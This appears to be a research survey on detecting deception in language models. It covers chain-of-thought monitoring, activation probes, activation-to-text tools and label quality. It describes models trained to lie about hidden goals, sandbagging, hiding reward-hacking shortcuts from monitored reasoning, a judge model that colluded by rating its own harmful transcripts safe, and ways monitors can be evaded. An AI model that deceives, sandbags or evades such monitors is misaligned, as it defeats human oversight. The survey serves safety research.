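It also fails when the question has no public answer. In a control test, the judges performed at chance on models' denials about themselves, which they could not check against any outside fact. Many of the lies that worry people most are of this kind, including a model's false denial that it has a hidden goal. A judge can check an agent's account of its own work, but only with a record of what the agent did.

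General knowledge also does little to help readers notice when a report leaves out an awkward result or gives too much weight to a favorable one. EleutherAI noticed this when it used AI agents for its own research. The agents' misleading judgments about evidence did not always contain a checkable false claim.

Judges may also find some signs of deception in the wording. EleutherAI noticed that models often denied a true statement at once, but sometimes hedged or added a preamble before asserting something they knew to be false. Such hedging or preamble would be a cue in the ordinary sense, like a human liar's hesitation. So far the evidence is anecdotal, and the experiment with identical replies shows that a judge can easily succeed without such a cue.

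### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can provide evidence of what the model believes, which a fact-checker lacks. In the gender example, the reasoning showed that the model knew what it denied knowing.

Reading a model's reasoning has worked well in practice. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* described using one language model to watch another, o3-mini, for reward hacking in programming tasks. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A monitor that read o3-mini's reasoning could be far more effective than one that saw only its actions and answers, and GPT-4o was able to monitor o3-mini despite being a weaker model. The judge that Cooney and colleagues built to read reasoning was also the only one of their detectors that still performed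 well on models trained to lie.

But a model doesn't have to write down what drives its answer, as the starred questions showed. Anthropic says it treats reasoning transcripts cautiously when investigating misbehavior, because they may not be faithful. Training can also make them less informative. If a model earns a lower score whenever it mentions a shortcut, it can improve its score by no longer using the shortcut or by using it without mentioning it.

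Google found out by accident what this can do. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain that the company doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning, and give as an example a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

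| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have seen talk of shortcuts fall by more than half and might have concluded that the training was working. The model's solutions suggested that it wasn't. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 percent, then unmentioned shortcuts went from about 11 out of every 100 at the start to about 46 out of every 126 at the end.

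This was one small run that did not contribute to any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. But when Google did a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline, rather than training in general.

The run does not show that the model meant to hide anything. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, and leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning raised it. Whether the model meant to hide them makes little difference to someone relying on the reasoning. At the end, nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning, so it was still worth reading, but finding no shortcut there had become much weaker evidence of honesty.

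Companies can avoid this mistake, but written reasoning may become less revealing for other reasons. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because no test for it existed yet. A model with that ability could leave out incriminating steps if it had a reason to.

Some reasoning may also stop appearing in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it do some of its thinking outside the usual written sequence. This account is secondhand, and it is unclear how much of the reasoning would go unwritten. A judge who reads only text could not follow the unwritten part, but a probe could still read the model's activations. FAR.AI's *SynthDeception*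 (2026) reports that probes can already outperform leading models that monitor only an agent's actions.

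## The case for reading a model's internal activity

Suppose someone asks two language models whether they secretly steer customers toward a particular cloud-computing company, and both say no in the same words. One is lying, because its developers trained it to steer customers this way, while the other has no such goal and is telling the truth. A detector that reads only the question and the answer must give both the same score, because the inputs are identical. Over many such pairs, its AUROC would be 0.5, however capable it was.

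The main argument for internal-state detectors is that the two models computed their identical answers in different ways. A detector that reads their activations could therefore find a difference that the answers don't show.

A text reader can overcome this problem if it knows something about the speaker. EleutherAI's judges beat chance on identical replies because the questions differed, and the judges could guess which answers Gemma knew. More text can help too. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes a model trained to use the word "incidentally" whenever it answers a physics question, and to deny having any such goal. Nobody could tell from the denial alone that it was false, but someone who read fifty of the model's physics answers would probably notice the repeated word. Denamganaï argues more generally in *On the Monitorability of Natural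 Language Autoencoders* (2026) that a detector with access to activations can outperform a transcript reader only on questions that the transcript doesn't settle.

The argument also doesn't guarantee that reading activations will work. The model's activations must differ between lying and answering truthfully, and the detector must be able to find that difference. A model could learn to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex, without representing a hidden truth internally. FAR.AI's team thinks that more strategic lying, such as lying only when nobody can check, probably requires a model to keep track of the truth it is hiding.

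Recent models give us practical reasons to want a detector that doesn't depend on text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A judge model may also be untrustworthy. FAR.AI trained a model that judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except when a transcript showed the model itself helping with biological weapons. It always called those transcripts safe, although nobody had told it which ones were its own. A simple probe couldn't collude in this way, because it is only a weighted sum of numbers.

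### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe is linear, which means that its score is a weighted sum of activations plus a constant:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the activations at one layer for one piece of text, w₁ to w_d are the weights, and b is a constant. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into an estimated probability that the statement is dishonest.

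*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to train such a probe. Researchers tell a model to play either an honest or a deceptive person, then feed it the same statement in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth." They record the activations as the model processes the statement, but leave out the last five tokens (words or parts of words). The recording therefore ends at "The blue whale is the", which is too little text to tell whether the statement is true. Because the statement is the same in both cases, any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

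Suppose a model had only two activations, and training on four examples gave weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1.

| Instruction | h₁ | h₂ | Score (2h₁ − h₂ − 1) | Estimated probability of dishonesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% |
| Honest | 0 | 1 | −2 | 12% |
| Dishonest | 3 | 2 | 3 | 95% |
| Dishonest | 2 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

Training finds the weights by gradually reducing a penalty, log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is 1 for dishonest examples and −1 for honest ones. The penalty is small when the score has the right sign and grows when it has the wrong one. It averages 0.20 in the table, compared with 0.69 if the weights and the constant were all zero, which amounts to guessing.

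Researchers often judge a new reply by using the probe to score every piece of text in it and averaging the scores. They also need a threshold, which they can set by running the probe on ordinary conversations and choosing a score that only 1 percent of them exceed.

Real probes work the same way with more numbers. In Qwen 3.6 27B, each layer has 5,120 activations for each piece of text, so a linear probe at one layer has 5,120 weights and a constant. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so running the probe adds very little computation.

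A polygraph also looks for lies in something other than words, by recording breathing, sweating and blood pressure, which change under stress. An honest person who fears being disbelieved may show these changes, while a calm liar may not. The polygraph's value for screening employees is disputed. A model's activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to neural activity in a brain, are much more directly involved in producing a lie. The model computes its answer from them, so a belief that affects the answer must be present in them in some form.

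Like a polygraph's readings, a model's activations don't directly identify lies. A probe trained on activations from a model told to play a deceptive person may have learned to detect acting rather than deception.

### What a probe adds to a text reader

Much of the recent work builds on probes that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained in 2025 on simple facts like the one about the blue whale. They tested the probes on very different behavior, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on such datasets. In a role-playing test, the probe caught 96 percent of lies at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, though Cooney and colleagues got only 73 percent after correcting how the threshold was set.

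The probe's generalization from trivial facts to concealed insider trading is impressive. But high scores on such tests don't show whether anyone needed to read the model's activations. If a transcript shows a model receiving a confidential tip, buying the shares, and then telling its manager that it used only public information, a careful reader can find the lie without a probe.

Avi Parrack and colleagues used a more demanding comparison, also in 2025. They measured how much adding a probe improved a text reader's performance. Suppose a text reader and a probe each have an AUROC of 0.90, and together they reach 0.91. The probe has added only 0.01, because it mostly flags lies the text reader would have flagged anyway. An equally accurate probe that made different mistakes might add much more. In Aletheia's Quest, access to the suspect model's internals added 0.019 to EleutherAI's text-only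 score.

A reader who sees only the text scores 0.5, or chance, on the two identical denials, so any score a probe gets above that is a gain. Testing a probe on such lies requires models that have something to hide.

### The AI Security Institute's study

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors, first on models instructed to lie and then on models trained to lie:

- A reasoning judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the transcript, including the written reasoning but not the instruction to lie. It rated its confidence that the model was lying from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie.
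- A response probe followed the 2025 method and averaged its score over the model's reply.
- A follow-up probe read the activations at the moment the model answered "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it had just lied. Its training examples were true and false answers about which country a famous city is in.
- An unrelated-questions classifier used the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" on 50 questions that had nothing to do with the suspected lie.

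For the instructed lies, the researchers used 31 openly available models with 2 billion to about 1 trillion parameters. Each model answered trivia questions under 64 instructions that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Half of the lying instructions also told the model to keep up the lie if challenged.

All four detectors worked reasonably well and, at least for instructed lies, did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a model's general capability and a detector's accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

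The results for individual models also show how much the judge depends on written reasoning. On Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, which don't normally reason in writing before they answer, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 52 to 60 percent, while the other three detectors scored 70 to 84 percent. The judge apparently didn't classify a model as definitely lying based only on a wrong answer to a trivia question.

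The researchers then trained two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to lie about each of seven hidden behaviors, one behavior at a time. This produced 13 lying models, since one of the 14 combinations didn't lie consistently enough to use. Some secretly assumed the user's gender, invented citations when asked about AI safety, or answered math questions wrong, but only in English. Others praised themselves in comparisons with rival models, flattered people who seemed to be Anthropic researchers, or steered users away from requests that could harm animals. All of them denied the behavior when asked.

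To create each one, Cooney and colleagues wrote instructions describing the behavior and collected responses from an ordinary model that followed them. They had another model make small edits to the responses, then removed the instructions and trained the Qwen model on the edited responses. They kept a denial for the test only if the model's written reasoning clearly showed it knew about the behavior it was denying.

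The reasoning judge had a median balanced accuracy of 82 percent on these models. The other three did much worse than they had on instructed lies:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
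| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector would flag 1 percent of ordinary conversations. If the response probe also flagged 1 percent of the honest answers in this test, a balanced accuracy of 52 percent would mean it caught only about 5 percent of the lies. Yet its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies above honest answers. Under the bell-curve assumptions, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 68 percent, which is well above chance but no better than the estimate for combined cues in human liars.

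The three detectors also seem to have failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model written instructions to assume the user's gender and deny it. The response probe and the unrelated questions still scored 50 and 51 percent, so they probably could not detect this kind of lie. The follow-up probe scored 85 percent, so its failure on the trained models seems to come from the training, which may have changed how the model represents the lie or how strongly.

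The judge scored 82 percent on a test that gave it a large advantage, because it was the only detector that read the models' reasoning. Training had taught the models to mention their secrets in their reasoning, and the researchers then discarded every denial where the reasoning left the secret out. The result therefore doesn't show that reading text is better than reading activations. The test also excluded cases where a model kept its belief out of both its reasoning and its answer, which is where a probe would be most useful.

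Cooney and colleagues conclude that no current detector can support confident claims about what a model believes, though a weaker signal may still help as one tool among several. They also suspected that a probe reading one layer was too limited.

### FAR.AI's study

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tried larger probes and far more training data. They collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of datasets, with equal numbers of honest and dishonest examples.

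About three quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. For example, a model gives a false answer, the user asks whether it answered accurately, and the model says "No." The label applies only to that last reply, which is honest. This prevents a probe from succeeding just by detecting that the conversation contains something false.

Nearly all the lies in the training data contradict either something in the transcript or a well-known fact. This makes them easy to label, and researchers can reuse the labels for any competent model. The important test was whether a probe trained on these lies could also detect lies that the transcript doesn't reveal.

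Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe. The simplest averaged the scores of six linear probes, each at a different layer. The most flexible, which they call an axial probe, is a small neural network that reads the same six layers across the entire last question and answer. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the axial probe has about 7.6 million adjustable numbers, while the six linear probes together have about 31,000.

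To question a model about a statement, the researchers added "Did you respond truthfully?" and wrote the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". They used the difference between the probe's scores for the two replies as the final score. The results suggest that detectors can work on words a model did not choose, which FAR.AI's team had called an open question in March 2026.

The researchers tested almost exactly the situation described at the start of this section. One model had learned to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs to certain customers, and another had not. Both denied having this goal, and the researchers removed the models' written reasoning. The axial probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 percent of the honest denials.

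However, the two sets of denials came from models with different training. Anything that gave one model generally higher scores would also separate the two sets of denials, even if it had nothing to do with lying. This makes it important to compare lies and honest answers from the same model.

Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the Bird Labs model and seven models from the AI Security Institute about their own hidden goals, which they falsely denied having, and about one another's goals, which they truthfully denied having. As a simple comparison, they also asked each model whether it had responded truthfully and measured how much probability it gave to "No" relative to "Yes".

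| Hidden behavior | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, model's own yes-or-no probabilities | Lies caught by probe at 2% false positives | Lies caught by yes-or-no probabilities at 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Protecting animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
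| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Assuming the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assuming the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Doing badly at math in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |

The median AUROC was 0.91 for both methods. A model may answer "Yes" every time someone asks whether it was truthful, yet give "No" a slightly higher probability after a lie. Anyone who can see those probabilities can use this difference without training a probe or reading any other activations. These results support looking beyond a model's words, but they provide little evidence that probes are the best way to do it. But the two methods did well on different models, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

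The probe did worst on the math model, perhaps because there was little for it to detect. The math model's written reasoning tended to state that it was trained to underperform, while the gender models' reasoning stated that they knew the user's gender. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when Hollinsworth and colleagues put an example of the math model's own bad math earlier in the conversation. The model may not have connected the question with its behavior until it had an example.

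The Bird Labs model allows an even closer comparison, because its goal depends on one line in its instructions. When that line identified the user as an enterprise customer, the model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers about graphics processors, the chips used for AI. When the line identified a free user, the model never recommended Bird Labs. It denied having a hidden goal in both cases.

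The probe's AUROC for these denials was 0.997 with enterprise customers and 0.75 with free users. The model doesn't pursue the goal with free users, so its denial to them is arguably true, and the lower score doesn't mean the probe missed lies. A perfect detector would score about 0.5 there, because it would be comparing honest answers with other honest answers. At the threshold that caught 94 percent of the lies to enterprise customers, the probe flagged only 2 percent of the denials to free users.

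Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that models had not been trained to tell. They found multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to a different answer. When the model followed the hint, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without it, and checked how the probe scored a false "Yes". With the larger models, the axial probe caught between 53 and 97 percent of these lies while flagging at most 7 percent of honest answers. The models' own yes-or-no probabilities again separated lies from honest answers about as well.

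The probes did better than the models' own probabilities on political questions that Chinese models often answer falsely. For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe had an AUROC of 0.98 or more, while the probabilities never exceeded 0.96. But the researchers used only answers that a judge considered clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded more than 80 percent of the answers. The truthful answers also came from just a few of the 90 questions, so a probe could have gained some accuracy by recognizing the topic.

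In a simulated workplace where some agents secretly carried out a harmful side task, the best probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions.

### Why the two studies differ

Both studies tested probes on the same seven hidden behaviors, but the Institute reported a balanced accuracy of at most 65 percent and FAR.AI reported AUROCs mostly above 0.9.

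Part of the gap comes from comparing different measures. The Institute's follow-up probe had an AUROC of 0.75. In the closest comparison Hollinsworth and colleagues could make, their axial probe had a median of 0.94 on the same seven behaviors. They left the model's written reasoning in place, so a confession in that text may have raised the score. When they removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the median fell to about 0.90.

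The type of probe also mattered. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained single-layer linear probes on their large dataset and got medians of 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Reading several layers and many pieces of text could therefore account for between half and all of the improvement. Any remainder could come from the larger training set, the choice of questions or the honest answers used for comparison, but the study doesn't separate these. They also used only the newer of the Institute's two Qwen models.

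The results are closer at a strict threshold. With a false-positive rate of 2 percent, FAR.AI's probe caught a median of 37 percent of the lies from the seven models, for a balanced accuracy of about 68 percent. The Institute's figure was 65 percent, only slightly lower, even though FAR.AI chose each threshold using the honest answers from the same test. The newer probe ranks lies above truths much more reliably, but it would still miss most lies if false accusations had to be rare.

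### One probe or several?

A single probe may be unable to detect every kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and varied the layer, the facts, the pieces of text and the instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive. The choice of instructions explained about 71 percent of the differences in the probes' performance, and no other factor explained more than 3 percent.

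They then wrote 57 pairs of instructions. Some described a particular kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure, and others only varied the wording. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Standard instructions from the 2025 work | 0.69 |
| Best single probe for all ten datasets | 0.72 |
| Best deception-specific probe for each dataset | 0.80 |

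The largest gain was on a test in which models faced pressure to deny facts they knew. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.37, meaning it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies, as some of the probes in Aletheia's Quest did. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.70. On a test where the model had clear instructions to lie, the standard probe already scored 0.98, leaving almost no room for improvement.

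The 0.80 figure overstates what a user could expect, because the researchers chose the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. Studies of human cues have this problem too when they use the same data to pick the strongest cue and to measure it. In other experiments with artificial examples, though, probes matched to a known kind of deception often beat the standard probe even though they weren't chosen after seeing the results.

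Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on 80 percent of each dataset and tested them on the rest. These probes had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups, though some of it may have had nothing to do with lying. The difficulty was getting probes to transfer from one dataset to another.

Using a separate probe for each kind of lie makes sense for a company with a specific worry, such as models that hide their abilities in safety tests. It is less helpful when nobody knows what form a lie will take. More varied training data doesn't necessarily solve this. When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training examples on their 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 84 to 81 percent. FAR.AI's broader training produced a probe that worked on several unfamiliar kinds of lie,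 but its results ranged from nearly perfect to poor.

### Turning activations into text

A probe gives a score without an explanation. Researchers have also built tools that describe activations in ordinary language. These descriptions might reveal a lie that nobody thought to train a probe to detect.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a tool from two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a description of a list of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description must carry information about the activations. The method needs no examples labeled as lies.

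In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The tool's description of the model's activations mentioned "rabbit" before the model began the second line. The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned it back into activations, and used the resulting difference in activations to alter the model's computation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time. This suggests that the description had captured something the model was using.

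Anthropic used the tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool produced evidence that the model sometimes suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. A detector that examined only the model's output would have had trouble finding this.

But the descriptions can contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring words. They therefore use the tool to find possible explanations, which they then check by other means.

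In October 2026, Denamganaï tested how serious this problem is for one publicly released version of the tool. The test used the tool's second half to decide which of two descriptions better fitted a set of activations. When the wrong description came from a different conversation, the second half picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. When the wrong description differed only in a single false claim, it picked the right one just 60.2 percent of the time, in a sample of 35. The standard error was 6.7 percentage points, so the difference from the 50 percent expected by guessing could easily be chance.

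The second result matters more for lie detection, because an investigator usually knows what a conversation is about and wants to know something specific, such as whether the model believes that the user is a woman. The test conditions were also favorable, because the judge could compare each description with the actual activations, which a human reader couldn't do. The test covered only claims about the content of the conversation, and claims about a model's plans or beliefs may be easier or harder to get right.

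Asking a narrow question may work better than requesting a general description. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the activations behind the hidden-goal denials, but not the text, to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully, the oracle had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. On the two gender models, it scored 0.98 and 0.99. The oracle uses activations from every layer and the whole conversation, so it takes far more compute to run than a probe.

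Training a model against any of these detectors may teach it to evade the detector rather than stop lying, although FAR.AI's team argues that probes are harder to evade in this way than people often assume. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that Anthropic was shifting its interpretability research toward monitoring what models don't put into words. Some of the company's monitors are already built on tools that turn activations into text, but its researchers don't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defense.

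## Whether the lies used in tests are really lies

Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with labels, so wrong labels make the measured accuracy wrong too. Suppose a test has equal numbers of lies and truths, and someone mislabels 10 percent of each at random. A perfect detector would score only 90 percent. One that is really right 80 percent of the time would score 74 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1).

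Labeling errors that aren't random can raise a program's score. If the labels came from a panel of people guessing who looked dishonest, a program that learned to copy the panel would seem to detect lies almost perfectly, even if the panel was right only 54 percent of the time.

### Human lies

Laboratory researchers usually know which statements are lies because they told the participants when to lie. But these lies may not resemble the ones that matter outside the laboratory. Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues warn in *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* that participants may feel little emotion or motivation. If Ekman is right that high stakes help expose liars, laboratory lies will make cues to deception look weaker than they are in real life.

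Experiments could also make cues to deception look stronger than they are in everyday life. Outside the laboratory, people choose when to lie, and bad liars can often avoid it. An experiment that assigns lies at random makes bad liars lie too, sometimes with little time to prepare.

Lies in court have serious consequences, but researchers can be less certain who lied. Şen and colleagues labeled people in trial recordings as deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration, assuming "that the trial outcome is correct". Their best program matched these labels for 83 percent of the 59 people.

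Marty Tankleff and Jeffrey Deskovic would have counted as liars under that rule until they were exonerated. If such mistakes were random, they would make real cues look weaker. But jurors may be more likely to convict people who seem too calm or too upset. The verdicts would then partly reflect defendants' demeanor, and a program could score well by learning what jurors distrust. A verdict also doesn't establish which statements were false, since a guilty defendant may tell the truth about most of his day. Şen and colleagues judged whole people instead of single clips partly for this reason.

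Some researchers report how confident they are in each label. The *RODeCAR dataset README* (2024) describes a collection of speech from real investigations in which each recording has a confidence level between 70 and 100 percent. Anyone using the recordings can drop the doubtful ones, or train a program to predict 0.7 instead of a definite yes when the confidence is 70 percent.

The best field studies use cases in which other evidence later established the facts. Such cases are scarce, and Fitzpatrick and Bachenko (2012), in *Building a Data Collection for Deception Research*, say the shortage has held back research on high-stakes lies. The results are mixed. Vrij (2004) describes a study in which 99 police officers watched real suspects' interviews and judged 65 percent of the statements correctly. In ten earlier studies, mostly of students' lies, police officers and other professionals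 had averaged 55 percent. But when officers watched real people making public pleas, they did no better than chance, according to *The truth about lies* (2010).

The 65 percent is some evidence that serious lies can be easier to detect, but it may also reflect which lies researchers can use. They can confirm a lie only if the liar confessed or left evidence, so the study leaves out people who lie well enough to avoid both.

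### Reflex or strategy

With AI systems, the facts are often easy to establish, but the model's beliefs and aims are not. Smith and colleagues argued in November 2025 that researchers had no adequate set of examples of strategic deception, so they could not tell whether a detector for it worked.

Research on animals distinguishes between kinds of deception. A stick insect fools predators by looking like a twig, which it can't help. An opossum plays dead only when threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it let out, and then whine when it only wants to play. These animals can deceive without any idea of what others believe, but a poker player who bluffs has to consider what the opponent will conclude from the bluff.

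Researchers could test the dog by having its owner act skeptical. If the dog keeps whining in the same way, it has probably learned a habit. The same kind of test works for a model. One experiment trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user was called Alice. The model probably wasn't trying to make Alice believe anything in particular, and researchers could check by telling it that Alice already knew the answer. If it still gave wrong answers, that would suggest a reflex, because a strategic liar would have reason to change its behavior.

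A detector that works on reflexive deception may not work on strategic deception, since the two may have little in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues care more about strategic deception because developers can usually measure and reduce a reflex such as flattery through ordinary testing and training, while a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

### Role-play

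Models rarely deceive people in their ordinary role as an assistant, so researchers often give them a fictional one. In one scenario from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. There has been a security breach, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and also described its character's rigid posture and unwavering eyes. The answer would count as dishonest under MASK, but Smith and colleagues think the model was writing fiction.

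Researchers checked how believable MASK scenarios were by asking several Google models whether they would expect to see each set of instructions in real use. Every model except Gemma 3 rated most groups of MASK scenarios much less plausible than instructions written by real software developers. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro what job the writer of a MASK scenario had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

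This doesn't prove that the models had doubts while answering, because asking the question encourages doubt. The stage directions in Gemini's reply are better evidence, since Gemini wrote them before anyone asked whether the scene was real.

Sometimes a model knowingly gives a false answer but doesn't hide that it is false, which is hardly an attempt to deceive. In an early version of another test, the user said that a correct answer would help build a biological weapon and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then explained itself, in one case saying that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan.

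The same test also has a more ordinary problem. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key for one set of responses, and it disputed 34 percent of the labels on supposed lies and 13 percent of those on honest answers. They are unsure how much this affects published results. If every disputed label were wrong, a perfect detector would have a balanced accuracy of only about 77 percent. (When Anthropic's fellows had GPT-5 review their own suspected lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.)

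Labels can also miss lies. In a MASK scenario about a church with rodents, the label depends only on whether the model admits that the staff know about the rodents. One model admitted this, then invented a pest-control company and claimed that the rodents stayed away from the sanctuary, but its response still counted as honest under MASK's procedure.

One way to handle role-play is to decide in advance whether the model's beliefs or the character's count. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the beliefs that a model states consistently as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. By this definition, a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it says the Earth is flat. They defend the definition on the practical ground that a false statement can mislead a user whatever the model's reason for making it.

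One study collected 8,916 responses from three models, with false answers given while playing 15 characters, including an astrologer and a medieval physician. Many of the eight existing probes it tested failed to separate true answers from false ones, especially when both kinds followed the same instruction to play a character.

Three further tests suggested why. In one, the instructions asked for an answer in square brackets, and the researchers compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the correct answer. In another, the false answer was the more likely one, and in a third, the model played someone who privately believed the false answer. Every existing probe failed at least one test, but a new probe trained to avoid such confusions passed all three.

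Whether a model playing a character believes what it says is partly an empirical question. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin, who would have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". They used a probe on the model's activations to measure how far the model represented such claims as true, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model assert a claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded how often it stood by the claim.

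Instructions alone changed what the models said but had little effect on the probe's readings. Training had effects of very different sizes on Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Shift toward "true" | False claims defended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| More intensive character training | +0.12 | 62% |
| Harmful advice that made the model misbehave broadly | +0.28 | 56% |

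The last row isn't directly comparable, because its claims weren't a historical figure's beliefs, and the +0.28 covers only claims such as denials of historical atrocities. Still, ordinary role-play seems to leave a model's factual beliefs mostly intact, while some training changes them. Probe readings alone would be weak support for this, because von Klinski and colleagues often found probes responding to something other than truth. The challenges provide separate evidence. Models trained on answers in character defended true statements 65 percent of the time, so they weren't just backing down whenever someone objected.

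A model that plays a flat-earther at a user's request is therefore probably like the actor on stage, stating a knowing falsehood without lying.

### Instructions that change beliefs

Some instructions may change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be sincere. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, Gemini said it was Qwen. A researcher who knew what Gemini says without such instructions might label this a lie.

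Researchers tested whether Gemini was pretending by telling it that it could stop role-playing and asking it to describe itself. After a MASK scenario, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly. When it had simply been told that it was Qwen, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen, and changed its answer only after long questioning with convincing evidence or prompts designed to override its instructions. With the instruction "Pretend you are Qwen", it dropped the claim easily.

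Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. They consider obedience less likely, since a model that was only following instructions should also have kept up the role when told to pretend. This comparison isn't decisive, because the word "pretend" implies a role that the model can stop playing, while a model told that it *is* Qwen may not think the request applies. Under either explanation, "I am Qwen" is a poor example of a lie.

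The effect seems to depend on how plausible the identity is. Gemini easily dropped the identities of fictional characters and political figures, but a model has little direct evidence of which company made it, so a false claim about its maker may seem plausible. Similarly, if a hospital told a woman that her blood type was A, she would sincerely repeat it, even if she had said it was B the day before.

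### Four ways to get better labels

Testing for **knowing falsehoods** avoids having to prove a motive, but it still requires knowing what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues count a model as believing something if any of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a program the model has just run.
- The model says it reliably once researchers remove a pressure to say otherwise.
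- The model could have done well in training only by learning it.

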